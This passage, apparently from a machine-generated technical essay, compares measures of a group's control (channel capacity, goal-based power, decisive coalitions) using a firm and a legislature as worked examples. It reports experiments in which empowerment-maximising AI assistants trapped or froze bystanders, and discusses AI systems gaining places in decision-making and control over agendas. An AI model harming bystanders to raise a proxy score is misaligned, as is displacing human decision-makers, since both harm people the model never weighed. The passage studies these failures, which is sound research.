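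Whether that loss matters depends on why the managers failed to comply. If they misread their orders, the firm has lost only their errors. If they refused to run plants they thought unsafe, it has lost a safeguard that might sometimes have served the board's own interests. Capacity is the same in both cases, so an AI system rewarded for the board's score would recommend replacing the managers without needing to find out why they had failed to comply.

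It seems fairest to call the change a real gain for the board and leave open whether it is a gain for the firm. People who think a firm exists to carry out its board's decisions will say it is, while those who think the employees are part of the firm will say the firm has given up much of what its people could do.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of a population's power would count the managers' loss. If each person h has power I_h, the total is

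P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where the sum runs over all the people and ξ is a positive parameter. The formula gives the most weight to those with the least power. For a rough illustration, let ξ be 1 and use channel capacities in place of their goal-based measure of I_h. Suppose that a single owner with 0.92 bits takes the board's place, and that each of the four managers has 1 bit of control over a plant. The total is −1.34. After the machines arrive, the owner has 1 bit, the managers have none, and the total falls to −2.17. Even if the owner gets the five-target menu, it rises only to −2.07.

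This measure also depends on who is counted, but in the opposite direction from coordinated capacity. Adding a person lowers the total, or leaves it the same if that person's power is unlimited, so leaving people out can raise it. If the managers drop out of the population when they lose their jobs, only the owner remains and the total rises from −1.34 to 1. Heitzig and Potham intend the measure for all the humans whom an AI system affects, which would keep the managers in. An analyst who applied it only to current employees would record the dismissals as a large improvement.

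### Assistants that raised one person's score

Experiments have tested what happens when an AI assistant tries to raise one person's score and that score omits other people. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), now titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, presents a set of gridworlds for such tests, called Disempower-Grid. The experiments involve individuals rather than groups, and the assistants change the world rather than how the score is defined.

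Each world contains two simulated people, a user and a bystander. They walk towards a goal square, and in some worlds they collect a key first. Both can stand on the goal at once, and each earns a separate reward for reaching it, so they don't have to compete. An AI assistant, which doesn't know where either of them wants to go, learns by trial and error to increase a score for the user.

Yang and colleagues tried four such scores. One was an estimate of empowerment that assumes the user moves at random, instead of taking the maximum over all ways of choosing moves. The others were the variance of the user's final position, the number of places the user could reach, and the entropy of those places. They also varied what the assistant could do. In one world it could push and pull adjacent boxes, and in another it could only push them. In a third it had no body and could move any box, and in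 a fourth it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

In all four example worlds, and with all four scores, the assistant reduced the bystander's control while increasing the user's, even though its reward had no term for harming the bystander. In the push-and-pull world, it freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In the world with freezing, it froze the bystander more and more often as training went on.

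Yang and colleagues then generated 110 versions of the push-and-pull world by moving the key and the goal. An assistant that maximised the user's estimated empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. This rate does not indicate how common such harm would be elsewhere, because Yang and colleagues designed the basic layout by hand. They included a narrow passage because the effect requires a bottleneck, and started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as clear as possible.

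They tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant for joint empowerment, defined as the user's score plus the bystander's. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful layouts and did not significantly change it in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user.

Joint empowerment in this sense is the sum of two individual scores, not the capacity of a channel from the pair's joint action. The sum equals that capacity if the people do not interfere with each other and the sensor records both positions. Suppose the user can reach 8 squares and the bystander 4, so the pair has 3 + 2 = 5 bits. If an assistant lets the user reach 64 squares by confining the bystander to one, the pair has 6 + 0 = 6 bits. The group's measured control has risen under the same definition,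 even though the bystander can no longer move.

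## Checks on a definition, and measures that avoid the choice

Two people's combined control can rise while one of them is trapped, even if nobody has tampered with the definition. Before looking for safeguards, we should ask whether a group has one correct action variable that a more careful analyst would find.

### Is there a right definition to find?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that judging whether a system is an agent requires choices that the system itself does not determine. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

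The first two choices, about the boundary and the source of an action, affect channel capacity. Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick counts as part of the person for some activities and as part of the surroundings for others. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and where it is drawn can change important quantities, such as the best policy. Deciding what is the source of an action requires a list of causal variables, and the same system may contain an agent under one list but not under another. The choices about goals and adaptation do not affect capacity, but the choice about goals does affect measures based on what people can attain.

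The argument is informal, and Abel and colleagues say that a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame are still to come. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that choices must be made. They mention one way to rank frames, by how much each predicts or explains, and trace it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

The four-plant firm is a simple test of that idea. When the board takes its two decisions equally often, knowing which one it took removes 0.92 of the 2.08 bits of uncertainty about the count, and knowing every manager's setting removes all 2.08. Choosing by accuracy alone therefore favours the managers' behaviour, and it always selects the last link in the chain. But the plants' settings already determine the count, which leaves little to predict. The board is the more economical choice, because its decision takes only 1 bit to describe,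 while the managers' settings take 2.80.

Prediction is better at ruling out definitions than at choosing one. If the managers follow their union whatever the board resolves, the board's decision doesn't predict the plants' output, and an analyst who credits the board with that output is wrong in any frame. The prediction must also be about what would happen if somebody changed the input. Otherwise, an outside timetable that sets the output would look like an excellent action variable.

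So the reply to Abel and colleagues is partly right. The evidence rules out some definitions but leaves several, and the choice between them depends on what we want to predict and in how much detail. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert speeds exactly between frames. No formula converts the board's 0.92 bits into the managers' 2.32, and the data-processing inequality shows only which of the two can be larger.

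### Checks in order of use

An analyst should write the definition down before calculating anything, including the deciding body or representative, the menu, the members, the sensor variable, the time horizon and the assumed behaviour of outsiders. A written definition makes it easier to detect gains that come only from redefinition, such as listing a competitor's staff as members. Writing it requires no data beyond the statutes, payroll and similar documents. But writing down a bad definition doesn't improve it, and changes in the group may make the definition outdated. If the board acquires a third option during the year, the analyst can calculate the score with and without that option for both years.

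The definition is also safer when chosen by someone whose reward does not depend on the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend one of their measures for monitoring AI systems but not for training them, because rewarding a system for its score makes the measure unreliable.

The next checks are Tsiokos's two tests with a known answer, the single action and the outside timetable. Both should give zero bits. The single-action test shows when activity has been mistaken for control. For a firm, the analyst can restrict the board to "expand" and recalculate. The board's score correctly falls to zero, but the managers' coordinated behaviour still scores 2.32 bits, so anyone who had presented that figure as the board's control would discover the mistake.

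The test is more demanding when the scores are estimated from data. Suppose the board resolves to expand every quarter for three years, and an analyst picks six of the twelve quarters at random and labels them as if the board had made a different decision. The true mutual information between label and count is zero, but the standard estimate averages about 0.12 bits, because two small samples rarely match exactly. A score of that size from three years of real decisions would be poor evidence of any control.

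The timetable test catches outside decisions that the analyst has mistaken for the group's own, and a subsidiary can fail it. Suppose a parent company writes to the board each quarter, telling it which resolution to pass. The board always obeys, and the managers, who receive copies of the letter, follow it nine times in ten. The records match the original firm's and suggest a capacity of 0.92 bits. But if the board passed the other resolution, the managers would still follow the letter, so the board's capacity is zero. To detect this, the analyst needs some quarters in which the resolution and the letter differed.

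The third check restricts the inputs to those the group could produce, as Tsiokos's feasible empowerment does with a starting budget. Suppose the managers obey perfectly, the sensor records every quarter's count, and the firm can afford two expansions a year. Of the 16 possible sequences of four decisions, 11 contain at most two expansions, so the capacity for the year is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits instead of 4. Tsiokos warns that a test based on the starting budget can err in either direction when money comes in later. If the first expansion earned enough to pay for a third, 3.46 bits would be too low.

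Tsiokos also asks whether the agent can keep itself in existence. One simulation tested 64 combinations of how often the agent suffered damage and how much of its resources a repair used. The agent's median empowerment ranged from 0 to 2.32 bits, and empowerment counted as zero wherever no action within the agent's resources could reliably keep it intact. A comparable firm would be one that cannot meet next month's payroll, although its board can still pass resolutions.

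Money is only one of the limits on a group. A resolution that no agenda could bring to a vote should not count as an option, and neither should joint behaviour that the members have no means of arranging. An option that the directors would hate to use should still count, because capacity concerns what they could do. This check catches the most serious overstatements but requires the most information, including budgets, agenda rules and who can communicate with whom, which outsiders will rarely have in full.

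The analyst should then repeat the calculation with slightly different boundaries and menus. The board's score rises from 0.92 bits to 1.09 if the firm can also run two named plants, to 1.31 if one plant manager counts as a decision-maker, and to as much as 1.38 if passing no resolution counts as an option. The managers' score also depends on who counts as a member. If one of the four plants belongs to a contractor who isn't a member and always keeps it on high output, the remaining managers score 2 bits instead of 2.32. If the contractor sets that plant's output by tossing a coin, they score 1.29.

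Recomputing the score under nearby definitions catches scores that rest on one doubtful classification. The calculations take little computation, but each new option needs its own outcome probabilities, and if the group has never used that option, the analyst may have to estimate them from similar groups. The analyst should also decide in advance which definitions count as nearby, since otherwise it would be easy to pick only those that leave the score unchanged.

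The last check is to report several definitions together, as the next table does for three versions of the firm. In the second version, obedient machines have replaced the managers. In the third, an AI system has replaced the chief executive as well. It can set any number of plants to high output, and it follows the board's instruction nine times in ten.

| Version of the firm | Board's decision | Representative's outputs | Managers' behaviour, coordinated |
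|---|---|---|---|
| Human managers | 0.92 | 1.09 | 2.32 |
| Machines in the plants | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| AI system in charge of the machines | 0.53 | 2.32 | 0 |

A firm that reported only its highest score would publish the same 2.32 bits in the first and last cases. The full table shows that control over the plants moved from four people to one machine, while the board lost almost half of its control. This check also takes the most work, because each column needs its own channel probabilities. It doesn't determine which column counts as the firm's control, so a reader who wants a particular answer can still pick the column that gives it.

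### What past records leave out

Even a perfect record of what a group has done may not reveal its capacity. Imagine two firms whose boards have ordered expansion every quarter, with the same results. The first firm's managers would also obey an order to contract, but the second firm's managers would ignore it. The first board has 0.92 bits of control and the second has none. No statistical method can tell the two apart from their records, because they differ only in what would happen if the board ordered a contraction, which neither board has done.

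An agent's behaviour can also convey far less information than its empowerment allows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a person who pursues a fixed goal without randomness sends no information into events, however capable they are. If the original firm's board chooses to expand in nine quarters out of ten, its decisions carry only 0.43 bits about the count.

Habits like this are manageable as long as both decisions occur. The analyst can estimate the effects of each decision separately and then calculate the capacity for the best mix. This works only if the reasons for the decisions don't affect the plants in any other way, and boards that expand in booms violate that condition. A trial in which the board chose by lot would meet it, and a rule that lapsed on a fixed date might too. Without such evidence, a capacity figure relies on a model of how people would react to orders they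 have never received.

### Counting only individuals

Heitzig and Potham avoid having to define a group's action, because their individualism axiom makes a population's power depend only on the individual power I_h of each person h. Actions are assigned only to individuals, so nobody has to decide whether a signature or an order counts as the firm's action.

They measure a person's power by goals. For each goal g that person h might have, C_h(g) is the probability that h would attain it if h tried, given how everyone else is likely to behave. Later success counts for less. Individual power is then

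I_h = log₂ Σ C_h(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success over chance. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as for a panel of k perfect buttons. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. A person with two possible goals, each of which comes about half the time whatever the person does, then has −1 bit. Aggregate power P, the total that fell when machines replaced the managers, combines these individual scores and gives most weight to the least powerful people.

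Their main argument against capacity is that it has no clear meaning in terms of what people can achieve. An assistant that maximised capacity would offer a person as many options as possible, even though people make more mistakes when they have more options. In their model of a person who chooses better options more often but not always, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. This gives about six options when β and ζ both equal 2. Maximising capacity also gives no reason to ask for confirmation, but their assistant would sometimes do so in case the first order was a mistake. If one order in ten is a mistake and the person is patient, it would ask once before acting.

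These are good reasons for someone designing an assistant, and they also apply to boards, which can misread a long agenda. However, the list of goals now has as much influence on the result as the list of actions had. Let a single owner take the place of the four-plant firm's board, since the measure applies only to individuals. Suppose too that goals are final outcomes without discounting, a simplification that Heitzig and Potham use to compare the two measures. With ζ at 2, the owner's score depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes:

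| Possible goals | Owner's goal-based power | Owner's channel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Output mostly high, evenly split or mostly low | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Each of the five counts | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Each of the 16 combinations of plants | −0.15 | 0.92 |

The owner has the same two decisions and the same managers in every row. A finer description doesn't change the capacity but lowers the goal-based score, because "expand" fairly reliably produces mostly high output but does not reliably produce one exact combination. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure and encourage manipulation. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, which removes the need for a separate list of goals but makes the score depend on how detailed the model of the world is.

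The more serious question is whether the individualism axiom leaves out control that only a group has. Suppose 101 legislators vote on a bill by simple majority. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might have, so each legislator's 100 colleagues are treated as equally likely to vote yes or no. A legislator then gets the result they want 54% of the time, whether they want the bill to pass or fail. This gives each legislator −0.78 bits, compared with −1 for someone with no vote. If a coin toss replaced the legislature, each member would lose 0.22 bits, and the aggregate for all 101 would fall by the same amount if the parameter ξ is again 1. But the legislators as a body would lose a full bit of control over whether the law exists, provided officials reliably carry out the result.

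The measure counts some of the missing power, because a law that opens a trade to everyone increases what citizens can attain. But it counts the law only to the extent that legislators are likely to pass it, so a legislature that could legalise the trade tomorrow, but almost certainly won't, adds almost nothing to anybody's power. People who care only about what individuals can expect to achieve may find this acceptable, but it makes the measure a poor guide to what the legislature could do.

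In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which every group of people has a collective power, based on its ability to attain collective goals. That would restore the legislature's full bit, but it would require a model of how each group would act if it pursued a given goal, including whether its members could agree and who would follow whom. Building that model would again involve choosing an action variable. With 101 legislators, there would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups to model.

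Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also define control by goals but allow a collective to have it. On their definition, someone is in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper separates the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them, so the board could be the entity and the plants and managers the system. A board too divided to agree on any goal would lack control, even though its decision still has a capacity of 0.92 bits, so the definition captures something important that capacity omits. But Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so the analyst still has to choose whether the board, the managers or the chief executive is setting the goals.

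### How attaining goals relates to capacity

The two kinds of measure are connected, at least for one person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the person's goal as unknown to an observer who watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the resulting course of events, or how much the observer learns about what the person wanted. Beneath the two upper limits already described, they place a floor:

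floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

The lower bound on the left rises with Heitzig and Potham's individual power. If people usually achieve the goals they pursue, and no single course of events satisfies two goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result. Someone who can reliably attain many such goals must therefore have high empowerment. The reverse doesn't follow, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases where each link fails.

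In one case, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, which gives an empowerment of 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and helps with the goals, which gives only 3.70 bits. The person attains every goal with the second robot and none with the first. Maximising empowerment would select the first robot, for the same reason that printing resolutions on coloured letterhead raised the firm's score.

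In the other case, a person attains whichever of two goals they pursue 90% of the time. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal produces the other's result, the person never attains either. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the rewiring, because the observer can learn the new pattern. The same problem arises with the board whose managers reverse its orders. If the board wants at least three plants on high output and doesn't know that compliance is 0.1, it gets them in 0.4% of quarters instead of 95%, with no change in capacity. A goal-based measure detects the difference as long as the analyst models what the board believes.

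Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how much the measures disagree without such traps by generating 1,000 random environments with 50 starting situations each. The same situation scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation only 57.8% of the time. These conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and no results were swapped.

They also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that can be calculated from logs of past behaviour. It depends on how often people achieved the goal they were pursuing and how many of the possible goals came about on average. For the firm, if the board is treated as one person who wants either at least three plants on high output or at most one, these figures are 0.948 and 0.951. They give a limit of 0.77 bits, compared with a true value of 0.92. A log can therefore recover a useful amount, but it must record what the board wanted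 each quarter as well as what happened. If the board wants expansion only when demand is already pushing output up, the 0.77 bits are no longer evidence of control.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove all of this for a single human and leave the case of several humans with separate goals for later work. Applying it to a board requires assuming that the board has a goal and acts on it as a person would, and disputes about group action are usually about that assumption.

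### Counting who can settle a question

A third approach uses social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, and leaves out both capacity and goals. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux wanted to know how people would notice if they were handing their decisions over to machines (RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, 2026). Moon and Boudreaux answer with a model in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

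Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce human control. Humans may lose their places in decision-making, AI systems may gain places, or AI systems may control which alternatives reach the humans who decide.

A board of three that decides by majority illustrates the counting. Any two members form a minimal coalition, so there are always three.

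| Members of the board | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people, one AI system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One person, two AI systems | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Three AI systems | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In every row, the capacity of the board's decision is 0.92 bits and Coleman's power to act is 1/2. Neither figure changes when the second AI system joins, even though humans then lose the ability to settle anything on their own and the AI systems gain it. A first version of the count also needs only the membership list and the voting rule. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the count over time and setting minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, because gradual changes may never look alarming one at a time.

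In one end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be an AI system whose word is final or a human dictator, so the number of coalitions means little unless we also know who is in them.

Unlike the individualist measure, this approach includes the legislature's power to make law, because it is based on who can produce the body's decision. For the same reason, it usually rests on an unstated assumption that the ratified decision is the group's action. The measure would not change if every official ignored the legislature, because the same coalitions would still be decisive in the chamber. The formal rules also would not reveal an AI system that chaired the board and chose the order of the votes. Moon and Boudreaux recognise agenda control as a danger, but measuring it requires knowing which options reach a vote, which raises the problem of the menu again.

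An analyst could instead ask which coalitions are decisive for the plants themselves. With compliance at 0.9, two directors who agree to expand get all four plants to high output in 66% of quarters, and at least three plants in 95%. Whether those two directors count as decisive depends on which result the analyst requires and how often it must occur.
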